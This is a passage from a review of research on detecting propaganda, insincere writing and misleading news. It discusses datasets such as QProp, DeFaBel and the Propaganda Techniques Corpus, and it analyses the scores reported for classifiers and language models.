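Scores fell in every test. The two QProp columns are only roughly comparable, because the researchers had to divide the articles differently to keep five propaganda outlets out of training. On QProp, character sequences held up much better than words. More varied training data also helped. The average F1 for character sequences was 0.35 with one propaganda outlet in training and 0.64 with five. About 11% of the articles in that test were propaganda, so flagging every article would have given an F1 of about 0.2. Both averages are higher than that, so propaganda outlets seem to share some habits of style.

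But even a perfect score on unseen outlets would show only that a classifier can recognise articles from the kind of outlet that Media Bias/Fact Check calls propagandistic. QProp has no ratings of whether individual articles are false or misleading. Like *Prta*, Proppy leaves out card stacking. Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues give the example of a story that presented Senator Joe Manchin as almost alone among Democrats in showing respect at the 2018 State of the Union speech. Pictures from the chamber showed that he was not the only Democrat standing.

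Volkova and Jang (2018), in *Misleading or Falsification?*, tried to predict both how a text deceives and what type of deceptive news it is. They found text that falsifies easier to identify than text that misleads. Biased language, moral vocabulary and the connotations of words, combined with a text's content, were more useful than syntax and style. This makes sense, since a writer who misleads with accurate statements still has to choose words that favour one side. These features would not help detect the selective use of facts in neutral prose, such as the ten burglary reports.

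### Unseen outlets since 2024

Researchers have since moved from word counts to neural language models and much larger collections. In *Yesterday's News*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024) assembled 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, again with labels from Media Bias/Fact Check. They scored their model with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect sorting and 0 for guessing, and depends less than F1 on how common the targets are.

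The coefficient fell from 0.48 on familiar publishers to 0.37 on unseen ones, a smaller drop than the researchers expected, perhaps because the training data were so varied. It did not drop on articles about COVID-19, even though the model had trained only on other news. It fell much further when the researchers excluded all publishers of one political leaning from training, from 0.56 to 0.19 without the right-wing publishers and from 0.49 to 0.30 without the left-wing ones.

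This does not necessarily contradict Potthast and colleagues' finding that left-wing and right-wing extremists write alike, because the tasks differ. Verhoeven and colleagues' model had to tell reliable right-wing publishers from unreliable ones, and a model that had learned to treat partisan writing as a sign of unreliability would probably flag both. The model's F1 on the reliable publishers did fall, from 0.95 to 0.60.

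Researchers now study whether detectors rely on such shortcuts. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) tests seven misinformation detectors on 14 existing benchmarks and adds two new benchmarks to check whether the detectors can identify factually incorrect claims.

In *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026) tried to make a propaganda classifier more robust by giving it information about genre and persuasion. Here too, an article's label depended on its source. The propaganda articles came from five sites set up after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and the reliable ones came from established newspapers. An earlier model had separated the English articles with 99.7% accuracy, which the researchers found suspicious. Annotators of a small French sample found false information in at most about 30% of the propaganda articles but called 70% of them subjective.

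The new model starts with 300 numbers that summarise an article's vocabulary. Other programs supply 35 more: three for genre (reporting, opinion or satire), nine for topic, and 23 that count persuasion techniques such as loaded language and repetition. A small neural network then combines all 335 into a propaganda score. Faye and colleagues tested this hybrid model and a vocabulary-only version in four ways. The last column below is calculated from their results.

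| Test articles | F1, hybrid | F1, vocabulary only | F1 from flagging every article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Unseen outlets | 0.88 | 0.00 | 0.89 |
| Mainstream outlets of a new political leaning | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Mainstream outlets of lower credibility | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

Faye and colleagues correctly conclude that the hybrid is the more robust model, because the vocabulary model collapsed in two of the tests. But about 79% of the test articles were propaganda, and the hybrid never beat a program that flags everything. The vocabulary model's scores match those of a program that gives every article the same answer, "propaganda" in two tests and "mainstream" in the others.

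The hybrid did learn something in the credibility test, where its accuracy and F1 suggest that it correctly passed about half of the mainstream articles. The same calculation suggests that it flagged more than nine in ten mainstream articles from unseen outlets as propaganda. These are rough estimates, since the published scores are averages of five runs. Genre could mislead even a model with better scores. More than three-quarters of the propaganda articles were opinion pieces, so a model may learn to treat opinion as a sign of propaganda.

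### Labelling the page instead of the outlet

Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, measured how much propaganda a list of bad outlets misses. They collected 2,183 search results in nine languages and had trained annotators judge whether each page supported a particular pro-Kremlin narrative, such as the claim that sanctions against Russia mainly harm the EU. The label depended on what the page argued, not on its outlet or whether its statements were true.

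The researchers then combined several public lists of propaganda sites, including those behind QProp and Rashkin and colleagues' study. The combined list found only 35% of the supporting pages, and only 43% of the pages it flagged were supporting. Of the 251 supporting pages it missed, 69% were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers. One was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had failed to hurt Russia and had harmed Europe instead. An opponent of the Kremlin could sincerely hold that view, and the researchers stress that their label describes the text, not its author's beliefs or the newspaper's position.

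Programs that processed the text did better than the list. Three classifiers trained on the annotators' labels reached F1 scores of about 0.5, though they had only 388 supporting pages to train on and processed only the beginning of each page. Large language models needed only the page and a question about the narrative, with no training examples. The best, GPT-5.4, reached 0.71 on English translations and 0.73 on the original texts, and newer models may well do better.

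The most common mistake the smaller language models made was to treat any page about a narrative as support for it. They could count a neutral report on Russia's law against "gay propaganda" as an endorsement. Human annotators had similar trouble. When two of them disagreed, a third decided 62% of the time that the page did not support the narrative. Agreement between annotators was moderate, at 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

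Checking pages for a specific narrative improves on judging their style, because a page can support the narrative with sober prose and accurate facts. However, someone must identify the narrative before a program can look for it.

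## The DeFaBel experiments: deception separated from falsehood

The news collections described so far have labels for outlets, articles or narratives, but none records whether the author believed what they wrote. Someone who sincerely opposes vaccines and someone who only pretends to could publish the same false article. In *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?*, Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024) instead label a text deceptive when its author argues against their own belief, whether the claim is true or false. Their collection is called DeFaBel, for deception, factuality and belief.

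One of its claims is that camels store fat in their humps, which is true. Many people think the humps hold water. That gives four combinations, shown here with the number of texts of each kind in the first DeFaBel corpus, across all its topics:

| | Author believes the claim | Author doesn't believe the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **True claim** ("camels store fat in their humps") | Honest and accurate: 159 | Deceptive but accurate: 217 |
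| **False claim** ("camels store water in their humps") | Honest but mistaken: 229 | Deceptive and inaccurate: 426 |

One German participant was sure that camel humps don't contain fat, but explained sensibly why a pack animal needs a fat reserve for long journeys. Another, who believed that they do contain fat, joked that humps full of water would slosh from side to side. A reader would have no obvious way to tell which one was sincere.

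A perfect fact-checker used as a lie detector would flag every text that defends a false claim. It would flag 655 texts, of which 426 are deceptive, for a precision of 0.65 and a recall of 0.66. But flagging texts at random would give a precision of 0.62, because 62% of all the texts are deceptive. The researchers deliberately chose claims that people disagree about, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often accurate statements are insincere in ordinary life.

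### Recording belief before and after writing

For the first corpus, the researchers took 50 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common misconceptions. They asked 151 people how far they believed each answer, then scored the questions for disagreement:

score = [0.8 × (strong disbelievers − strong believers) + 0.2 × (all disbelievers − all believers)] ÷ respondents

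A score near zero can mean that opinion is evenly split, but a question on which nobody has a view also scores zero. The researchers kept the 30 most divisive questions by this measure and turned each into a statement. They asked participants to write convincing arguments for the statements they were given and promised a bonus for persuasive ones. Participants rated their own belief in each statement only after writing. In total, 164 people wrote 1,031 texts in German.

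Participants rated their belief in a statement from 1 (strongly believe it is true) to 5 (strongly believe it is false). The researchers labelled a text deceptive if its author answered 3 or higher, but 3 meant "absolutely no idea", and someone with no opinion is not arguing against a belief. The researchers describe the ratings as evenly distributed, which suggests that perhaps a third of the "deceptive" texts came from people with no view.

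Participants reported their beliefs only after writing, which created another problem. According to cognitive dissonance theory, people feel uncomfortable when their actions contradict their attitudes, and may change their attitudes to fit. A participant who thinks that camels store water in their humps might convince herself that the humps store fat while arguing for that claim. She would then report believing it, and her text would be labeled honest in the corpus.

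Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, therefore collected a second German corpus and an English one with a new procedure:

1. Each participant saw five pairs of competing statements and picked the one statement they believed most strongly.
2. They confirmed that they believed it and gave their reasons.
3. They wrote one text for that statement and one for its counterpart, in random order. The researchers told them that the texts would appear in a public forum, to raise the stakes a little.
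4. They rated their belief again.

The second German corpus has 968 texts and the English one has 804, and half the texts in each are deceptive. Since each participant wrote one text of each kind, differences between writers are unlikely to be mistaken for differences between honesty and deception. The labels are still imperfect because some of the paired statements are not true opposites. For example, a person could believe both that phones can cause explosions at petrol stations and, as its counterpart states, that stations ban phones to prevent distraction.

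These participants may not have been deceiving anyone, either. They knew the exercise might require them to argue against their own beliefs, as a school debate does. In 2024, Velutharambath and colleagues had criticised older datasets because participants told to write something deceptive may not intend to deceive. The new procedure partly shares this weakness.

### What liars are supposed to write

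Psychologists have several theories about how lying affects language:

| Theory | Reasoning | Expected in deceptive texts |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Inventing a lie and keeping it consistent takes effort | Shorter, simpler texts, with fewer words like "but" and "except" |
| Distancing | Liars avoid taking responsibility for what they say | Less "I" and "me", more "he" and "they" |
| Reality monitoring | Memories of real events are richer than invented ones | Fewer sights, sounds, places and times |
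| Verifiability | Liars avoid details that someone could check | Fewer specific names, places and times |

The researchers also drew on Information Manipulation Theory, which predicts vagueness and missing detail. Reality monitoring and verifiability apply mainly to accounts of events. Someone explaining camel humps, sincerely or not, isn't recalling an event, so DeFaBel is a poor test of those two theories. It is a fairer test of cognitive load and distancing.

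To measure the cues, the researchers used readability formulas, counts of words and parts of speech, and LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories. They then calculated each cue's correlation with the deception label, which is approximately:

r = (difference between the group averages ÷ standard deviation) × √(share deceptive × share truthful)

In a balanced corpus, a correlation of 0.1 means the two groups' averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the cue follows a bell curve, a classifier using only that cue would be right about 54% of the time.

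Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, tested 128 cues on the first corpus and found none statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, 13 were significant, but chance alone would produce about six, and all 13 correlations were weaker than 0.1. The 2025 study found no significant cues in any of the three corpora.

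It also examined four older English datasets. Two of them, DecOp and a cross-cultural collection, consist of sincere and insincere opinions, mostly on divisive subjects such as abortion. Intention has true and false accounts of people's plans for the coming week, and the open-domain dataset has single true and false sentences on any subject. Several cues were significant in at least three of the four datasets. The table shows three of these cues, and a positive number means the cue was more common in truthful texts.

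| Cue | DeFaBel, first German | DeFaBel, second German | DeFaBel, English | Cross-cultural | DecOp | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of "I" | −0.01 | 0.00 | −0.04 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Length in words | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.09 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Words of insight, such as "think" | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The older datasets fit the theories fairly well, since liars wrote less and said "I" less often. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2020 comparison by Pasquale Capuozzo and colleagues, who found that cues linked to cognitive load followed similar trends in English and Italian. So some cues seem to recur, at least when people write about their opinions or their own lives. Others changed direction between datasets, such as LIWC's "authenticity" score, which was higher for truthful texts in both opinion datasets but for deceptive ones in the open-domain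 sentences.

The three cues in the table disappear or reverse in DeFaBel. Deceptive texts were slightly longer in all three corpora, the opposite of what cognitive load theory predicts. In the first corpus they averaged 90 words and punctuation marks, against 87 for the honest texts. The corpora are large enough to rule out cues as strong as those in DecOp, but weaker ones could have gone undetected.

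The researchers suspect that earlier successes came mostly from accidents of how each dataset was collected. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't prove it. DecOp defines deception much as DeFaBel does, since its participants also wrote against their own views, but the two datasets differ in subject and task. People may really write differently when they misstate their view of abortion than when they argue about camels, and only DeFaBel's participants had to persuade someone. The researchers similarly suggest that their own results may arise because persuasive writing hides the signs of lying, so that "the liar and the debater may be linguistically indistinguishable".

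### Classifiers on old and new data

Combining several weak cues might still produce a useful classifier. In the 2025 study, Velutharambath and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on the cues, fine-tuned a language model on the texts, and tested them all on topics absent from the training data. Each score below is the average of the F1 for deceptive texts and the F1 for truthful ones, so random guessing gets about 0.5.

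| Dataset | Best of four cue-based classifiers | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| DeFaBel, first German | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| DeFaBel, second German | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeFaBel, English | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Cross-cultural opinions | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| DecOp | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Intention | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Open-domain sentences | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The score of 0.37 is low because the model called every test text deceptive. Recording belief before writing raised the German scores only to about chance, so changes of belief probably weren't why the classifiers had missed the cues. A shortage of training data doesn't fully explain the poor results either. The cross-cultural dataset had only 800 training texts, little more than the 654 in the English DeFaBel corpus, but its classifiers still did better than chance.

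The 2024 tests on the first corpus had produced similar results. With its best prompt, Mixtral, an openly available language model, reached 55% accuracy on the texts used to compare prompts but only 51% on new topics, the same as guessing. Velutharambath and colleagues contrast this with classifiers from 2011 that used simple word sequences and reportedly exceeded 80% accuracy. They suspect that such classifiers learned traits of one domain. An earlier study by two of the researchers had found that deception classifiers transfer poorly between datasets, much as the news classifiers performed poorly on unfamiliar outlets.

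### Language models that trust the author

Large language models can attempt the task without being trained for it. The 2025 study used a short prompt that asked them to judge whether the author was being deceptive and said that intention mattered more than accuracy. Most of them answered "truthful" most of the time, a tendency called truth bias that people also have. On DecOp's test texts, GPT-4o-mini identified only 3% of the deceptive ones, though it was right about seven of the eight texts it labeled deceptive. On the English DeFaBel corpus, it labeled a smaller share of the deceptive texts as deceptive (9%) than of the truthful ones (16%).

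A longer prompt listed signs to look for, such as contradictions and strategic framing. The researchers also tried chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers. Here are the results for the English DeFaBel test set, which has 75 texts of each kind:

| Model | Longer prompt: deceptive / truthful texts flagged | With step-by-step reasoning: deceptive / truthful texts flagged |
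|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 10% / 14% | 86% / 90% |
| Llama-8B | 19% / 15% | 57% / 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23% / 29% | 41% / 43% |
| Llama-70B | 12% / 8% | 16% / 16% |
| GPT-4o | 12% / 11% | 17% / 8% |

Step-by-step reasoning made the smaller models label far more texts deceptive, but the increase was just as large for honest authors. Mistral's rise in recall from 10% to 86% therefore doesn't show that it got better at detecting deception. The two larger models mostly kept their truth bias. GPT-4o's 17% against 8% is a difference of only seven texts, which could easily be chance.

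Adding a few labelled examples similar in meaning to the text raised GPT-4o-mini's score on DecOp from 0.64 to 0.75, but its score on the English DeFaBel corpus stayed below 0.5. Nobody has yet found a reliable difference between sincere and insincere arguments in DeFaBel. If one exists, newer models may find it, since the models in this study are now well behind the best available.

The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers. Mistral judged an example of each of the four camel combinations truthful. In one, the author insisted that the humps hold water and called the fat theory a misconception, but did not believe this. Mistral accepted the argument as an honest correction of a common error. With the short prompt, it also wrongly accused 72 honest authors in the English corpus of deception, and in 58 of those cases it gave misinformation or a misrepresentation of facts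 as the reason. It treated mistaken authors as liars, although the prompt included a warning that authors can hold false beliefs.

It is unclear whether these explanations reflect how the model reached its answers, but they fit its errors. A model that uses accuracy as a sign of honesty will label sincere people deceptive when they are mistaken and miss deception when the claims are true.

### Insincere arguments as evidence

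Deception could also affect fact-checking indirectly, if programs use insincere texts as evidence. In the 2024 tests, Velutharambath and colleagues gave two language models a claim and a DeFaBel argument for it, and asked whether the argument supported the claim (always the right answer), contradicted it or did neither.

| Kind of argument | mDeBERTa, share correct | Mistral-7B, share correct |
|---|---|---|
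| For a true claim | 81% | 76% |
| For a false claim | 70% | 76% |
| Honest | 75% | 77% |
| Deceptive | 74% | 75% |

The author's sincerity made almost no difference to the results. The smaller model, mDeBERTa, did worse on false claims, perhaps because its knowledge of the world interfered with its processing of the argument. Ignoring sincerity is correct for this task, since an insincere argument can still support a claim. But it means that this step can't protect a fact-checking program from insincere evidence, so the program has to select reliable sources beforehand.

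### From camel humps to propaganda

The researchers caution that their participants had little to lose and wrote about neutral subjects, so lies told in court or under emotional strain may leave clearer traces. They also explicitly exclude fake news from the 2024 study because they consider it broader than individual acts of lying.

A more basic difference from propaganda that uses true facts is in what readers come to believe. When someone insincerely argues that camels store fat, readers who are persuaded end up with a true belief about camels and are wrong only about what the author thinks. Paltering leaves the listener with a false belief about the world. By DeFaBel's definition, the ten burglary reports would count as honest, since the reporters presumably believed every word. The definition could cover them only if it also applied to what a text implies, and the researchers have no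 texts labelled that way. Their longer prompt told models to treat misleading omissions as lying, but the researchers can't use DeFaBel to test whether models can do this.

DeFaBel's participants defended assigned positions for a small bonus, and their closest parallel in propaganda is a writer at a state broadcaster who has to do much the same. If untrained people can argue against their beliefs without detectable signs in the text, professionals with editors probably can too. The cues from the older datasets are unlikely to help much, because news reports seldom use "I" and an editor often decides their length. These are inferences, because none of these studies tested professional writers or political news.

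Even a reliable detector of insincerity would miss a lot of propaganda. A committed nationalist who selects only the facts that favour his country may believe everything he writes, but his readers are misled just as badly.

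## Tagging propaganda techniques whatever the truth of the text

Technique detection does not depend on whether a statement is true or whether its author believes it. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019) introduced the Propaganda Techniques Corpus, the dataset that most research on this task still uses. They labeled passages because a label for a whole outlet, as in QProp, can be wrong for individual articles.

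### The Propaganda Techniques Corpus

The corpus has 451 news articles, averaging 914 words each. Of these, 372 came from 13 outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had classed as propagandistic. One of those outlets, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133 articles. The remaining 79 articles in the corpus came from outlets without that label.

In early trials, the average crowd worker rarely recognised propaganda that matched their own beliefs, so the researchers hired six professionals from an annotation company and gave them definitions, examples and a flowchart. Two annotators marked each article independently, then met a third person to settle the final tags. The work took 395 hours.

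Even the professional annotators often disagreed. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly chance, the two pairs scored 0.30 and 0.34 for which passages they marked before their meetings, and 0.24 and 0.28 when the technique also had to match. The small difference suggests that annotators who marked the same passage usually gave it the same name. More often, only one of them had marked the passage. The final corpus kept 5,921 of the 11,122 passages that only one annotator had marked. Most of its 7,485 tags therefore seem to mark passages that one of two trained people missed at first, so a program that flags an untagged passage may sometimes be right.

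| Technique | What the annotators looked for | Tags |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Words with a strong emotional charge | 2,547 |
| Name calling or labelling | A label that the audience hates, fears or admires | 1,294 |
| Repetition | The same message over and over | 767 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem bigger or smaller than it is | 571 |
| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | 562 |
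| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Making the alternative seem frightening | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Playing on national or group feeling | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | One cause for something that has several | 233 |
| Slogans | Short, striking phrases | 172 |
| Appeal to authority | Someone's word as the only evidence | 169 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Two options presented as the only ones | 134 |
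| Thought-terminating cliché | Stock phrases that discourage discussion | 95 |
| Whataboutism | Accusing an opponent of hypocrisy instead of answering | 76 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Linking an idea to a hated group | 66 |
| Red herring | Irrelevant material that distracts | 48 |
| Bandwagon | "Everyone else is doing it" | 17 |
| Obfuscation | Deliberately unclear wording | 17 |
| Straw man | Refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view | 15 |

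Loaded language and name calling make up about half of the tags. Both can be used in true sentences, as can most of the other techniques. A straw man misrepresents someone, but the annotators identified it from the article without checking facts elsewhere.

### One accurate sentence, tagged twice

Suppose a local newspaper correctly reports, "The council closed two of its nine libraries in March." An annotator would tag nothing in this sentence. If an editor changed it to "The council callously axed two of its nine libraries in March," the annotator would tag "callously axed" as loaded language. A fact-checker could use the council's records to confirm the closures in either version, but no record could establish whether the council was callous.

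A program gets partial credit if it finds part of a tagged passage. When it gives the passage the right technique:

precision = characters in both the flagged and the tagged passage ÷ characters flagged

recall = characters in both the flagged and the tagged passage ÷ characters tagged

If the program flags only "axed", its precision is 4/4, its recall is 4/14 and its F1 is 0.44. If it flags both words but labels them as name calling, it scores zero. The researchers average precision over all flagged passages and recall over all tagged passages.

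Da San Martino and colleagues built a baseline by training BERT, a language model from 2018, to assign each word to one of the 18 techniques or to none. Their second model, which *Prta* uses, first estimates whether a sentence contains any technique. It converts this estimate into a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its scores for each word by that weight. When the weight is close to zero, the model marks nothing in the sentence.

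| Task | F1, BERT | F1, with the sentence weight |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sentence contains any technique | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Find the exact words | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Find the exact words and name the technique | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The sentence weight helped a little. On the easiest task, both models clearly beat a program that flags every sentence, which would score 0.39. On the hardest task, their highlighting would be very unreliable.

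### Card stacking

If the council also opened three larger libraries in March and the newspaper left them out, readers of the plain sentence would probably conclude that the library service was shrinking. This kind of omission is called card stacking, and none of the 18 tags covers it.

Da San Martino and colleagues deliberately left card stacking off the list. They wanted only techniques that annotators could judge from the article itself, and card stacking "would require comparing against external sources of information". They did not follow this rule completely, since an annotator has to know about the other causes to recognise causal oversimplification. But annotators often know those causes from general knowledge, whereas they would have to look up the three new libraries.

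As a result, the list covers how a writer words the facts but almost entirely leaves out which facts the writer chose. Even a model that reproduced every tag perfectly would leave the plain library sentence untagged, because the annotators would have done the same.

The field's own descriptions of propaganda give the selection of facts a prominent place. Yu, Da San Martino and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles*, name "selectively conveying facts" as one way propagandists persuade. Creanga, Lihor and Dinu (2026), in *Unmasking Propaganda*, describe propaganda as often highlighting some facts while playing down or ignoring others. Yet both teams test their programs on the corpus's list, which leaves out the selection of facts.

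A newer list does include cherry-picking. In *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, Menzner and Leidner (2026) define 38 types of bias, drawing on 26,464 sentences from news collections, users of their bias-detection tool and their own reading. Their example of cherry-picking is a conservative German newspaper's report of a poll about ARD, a public broadcaster. The newspaper stated that only half of the respondents considered ARD's programmes politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left, but it left out the 19% who thought they leaned right. The German Press Council reprimanded the newspaper for this.

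An alert reader could have suspected an omission, because half plus 22% leaves more than a quarter of the respondents unaccounted for. Menzner and Leidner suggest other clues, such as the complete absence of opposing voices, but concede that cherry-picking may be hard to detect in a sentence without more context. Under their rules, every type of bias must be identifiable from one sentence or paragraph, so the new category can catch only omissions that leave a trace in the text. The library sentence has no such trace. The rules also exclude bias that appears only across many articles, such as the ten burglary reports. To find such omissions, a program has to retrieve the missing facts, as some fact-checking methods try to do.

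### Loaded language and repetition

SemEval is a yearly series of competitions in which research teams test language programs on the same data. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (Da San Martino, Barrón-Cedeño and colleagues, 2020) describes one on propaganda techniques, which used 90 new test articles. The organizers merged or dropped the rarest techniques, cutting the list to 14, and again excluded card stacking. Of the 250 teams that signed up, 44 submitted results.

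There were two subtasks. In one, a program had to find the passages that used any technique, and the best team's F1 was 0.52. In the other, the organisers supplied the passages and the program only had to name the technique. The best team got 62% right, but its results varied widely between techniques:

| Technique | F1, winning team |
|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.77 |
| Name calling | 0.74 |
| Repetition | 0.55 |
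| Whataboutism, straw man and red herring | 0.25 |
| Bandwagon and reductio ad Hitlerum | 0.08 |

The top 13 teams all scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on loaded language, but between 0.19 and 0.55 on repetition. Repetition is less common, so the programs had fewer examples to learn from, though that explains only part of the gap. The runner-up scored 0.66 on flag-waving and only 0.53 on repetition, even though the 2019 corpus has fewer than half as many flag-waving tags as repetition tags.

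The main difficulty is that identifying repetition depends on the rest of the text, whereas a word like "callously" is loaded wherever it appears. The organisers' example of repetition is Martin Luther King's "I have a dream", in which they tag the word "dream" each time. A program that processes only the words "deeply rooted in the American dream" cannot tell that "dream" is repeated.

Several teams therefore added a step that checked the rest of the article. One measured how closely each passage matched the text around it and scored 0.43 on repetition. Another counted how often the passage occurred in the article but scored only 0.20. Counting is probably not enough because an article about libraries will repeat the word "library" many times even when the repetition isn't meant to persuade.

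Programs that work one sentence at a time do much worse. When Yu and colleagues classified single sentences, they got an F1 of 0.25 for loaded language and 0.05 for repetition. Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) left repetition out of the sentence-based detector in *When Agents Persuade* for this reason.

Processing a whole article lets a program detect only some repetition. The corpus defines repetition as repeating a message until the audience accepts it, but the average repetition tag is 17 characters long, so the annotators evidently marked mostly repeated words and short phrases. If a newspaper makes the same point in fifty articles, in different words each time, a program would have to compare the articles by meaning. The corpus can't be used to train a program to do that, because the annotators judged each article separately.

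### Later versions and the newest scores

The SemEval organisers moved to memes in 2021, to news in several languages in 2023, with 23 techniques, and to multilingual memes in 2024. According to Jose and colleagues, the English part of the 2023 data reuses the original 2019 corpus, with five techniques added. Other researchers have applied similar lists to new material. *ProBel* (Kmainasi, Shahroor and colleagues, 2026) used the 23 techniques on Arabic texts and 347 English articles. *Reasoning for Propaganda Detection via Label-Guided CoT Optimisation* (Afroz, Vardhan and Akhtar, 2026) tagged 1,266 Indian news articles with a list of 20 techniques that does not include card stacking.

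Recent scores range from poor to good, mostly because studies have tested detectors on different tasks. Jose and colleagues raised their detector's F1 from 0.30 to 0.82 by having it identify the sentences that used a technique instead of the phrases. The table shows four other studies, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Task | Best prompted model | Best model trained on tags |
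|---|---|---|---|
| Jose and Greenstadt | Find phrases that use six techniques | 0.16 (GPT-4) | 0.14 (the 2019 model) |
| Afroz and colleagues | Find passages and name the technique | 0.23 (Mistral) | 0.24 (Mistral) |
| Creanga and colleagues | List the techniques used anywhere in an article | 0.64 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.63 (DeBERTa) |
| Kmainasi and colleagues | Decide whether an English text uses any technique | 0.68 (Qwen2.5) | 0.74 (Qwen2.5) |

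The first of these studies, Jose and Greenstadt's *Are Large Language Models Good at Detecting Propaganda?* (2024), compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The language models look very weak beside the SemEval winner, for which the paper gives a score of 0.67, but that score appears to come from the subtask in which the organisers had already marked the passages, so the 2019 model is a fairer comparison. The language models flagged far too much. With a simple prompt, GPT-4 found 46% of the tagged expressions of doubt, but its precision was below 5%. Jose and Greenstadt wonder whether some of these flags were correct and the annotators had missed the passages. Some probably were, since one annotator often missed what another marked, but hardly enough to raise the precision to a useful level.

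Afroz and colleagues' score of 0.24 is the newest for the full task on the original corpus. They give partial credit slightly differently, but the result is close to the 0.23 of 2019. On Kmainasi and colleagues' yes-or-no task, GPT-5 scored 0.66, below a much smaller model trained on the tags. Training probably helps a model learn how strong a phrase must be before these particular annotators mark it. Neither study shows how well the best current models would do, because Afroz and colleagues used fairly small models and even GPT-5 is now well behind the best available.

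Creanga and colleagues describe their 0.64 as a new record for the 2020 naming task, but their models only had to list the techniques in an article, whereas the 2020 teams had to name the technique in a given passage. Gemini scored 0.94 for loaded language and 0.63 for repetition. The 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because the 2019 figures imply that about 380 of the 451 articles contain loaded language, so a program that answered "yes" for every article would score about 0.91. The repetition score is more encouraging, since the model had the whole article to work with. When the researchers also asked for explanations, GPT-4.1 found 95% of the techniques, but its precision fell to 0.37.

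### Journalists and honest campaigners use the same devices

King's speech is a strange entry in a list of propaganda examples. Its inclusion points to a serious objection, which is that a tagger may mark ordinary journalism and honest advocacy as readily as propaganda, because they also use emotional words, slogans and expert opinion.

The corpus gives some support to this. One of its examples of a slogan is "'BUILD THE WALL!' Trump tweeted", in which the reporter is quoting someone else. Jose and colleagues count only 13 non-propaganda articles among the 370 they took from the corpus. Outlets without the propaganda label supplied about 18% of the corpus, so if Jose and colleagues counted every article with at least one tag as propaganda, which seems likely, most of the articles from those outlets must have had a tag too.

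*Fine-tuning with Hierarchical Prompting for Robust Propaganda Classification Across Annotation Schemas* (Stähelin, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on tweets about Russia's war in Ukraine. Without training on labelled tweets, the models often classed news and critical commentary as propaganda when they contained words such as "genocide" or "nazi". A reporter covering an accusation of genocide can't easily avoid the word. Training greatly reduced these errors, and most of the remaining ones involved highly polarised tweets.

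In *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, Huang and McKeown (2022) examined about 40 false articles written by people. Only about a third used propaganda techniques, so even a perfect propaganda tagger would have missed most of them. More than half mixed falsehoods with correct information, and often only one or two claims in an article were false.

They imitated this mixture to create PropaNews, a set of 2,256 articles for training detectors, half of them real and half partly false. To make a false article, they:

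1. took a genuine news article and used a program to pick its most important sentence;
2. had a language model replace that sentence with a plausible new one, and discarded any replacement that followed from the original;
3. added an invented statement from an authority to 30% of the false articles and loaded language to another 30%;
4. asked crowd workers to check the new sentences, and kept only those they judged inaccurate.

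They then tested detectors on articles that fact-checkers had investigated, and measured how often a detector ranked a false article above a real one. Guessing would give 50%. On PolitiFact articles, one detector scored 65% when trained on the full set and 62% when trained on a version without the two propaganda devices. On Snopes articles, it scored 53% either way. Including the devices helped a second detector more, by 8 points on PolitiFact and 3 on Snopes. The devices therefore help modestly in detecting false articles, and the benefit varies by detector and source.

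Huang and McKeown also concluded that real articles from PolitiFact contain little of either device, but this is weak evidence against the objection. They did not count the devices. They used a score for the overall similarity of two collections of text, which was 17.1% between their generated articles and PolitiFact's false ones, but only 7.3% between the generated articles and the real ones. Differences in subject or general style could produce the same gap. They also report that more than 73% of news articles contain authorities, which is to be expected because reporters often quote experts.

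A tag describes the text and doesn't judge its author. Menzner and Leidner point out that successful campaigns for polio vaccination often relied on emotional appeals. A tagger that marked those appeals would be correct, even though the cause was good. Annotators also seem to agree more on techniques than on purposes. When Stähelin and colleagues had annotators label tweets by what the author was trying to achieve, such as shifting blame, agreement was 0.31, compared with 0.59 for an existing list of techniques.

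This reply works only if people use the tags as descriptions. A reader who sees "callously axed" highlighted can decide whether the council deserved it. But Kmainasi and colleagues class a text as "propagandistic" if it has even one tag, which turns a description of a few words into a verdict on the whole text. By that rule, King's speech is propagandistic, which is fair in the neutral sense of the word, because he wanted to move his audience, but most people would hear an accusation. A news report that quotes the speech would get the same label. The plain sentence about the two closed libraries would go unlabelled, even if the reporter had deliberately left out the three new ones.

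## Half-truths in political claims and automated fact-checking

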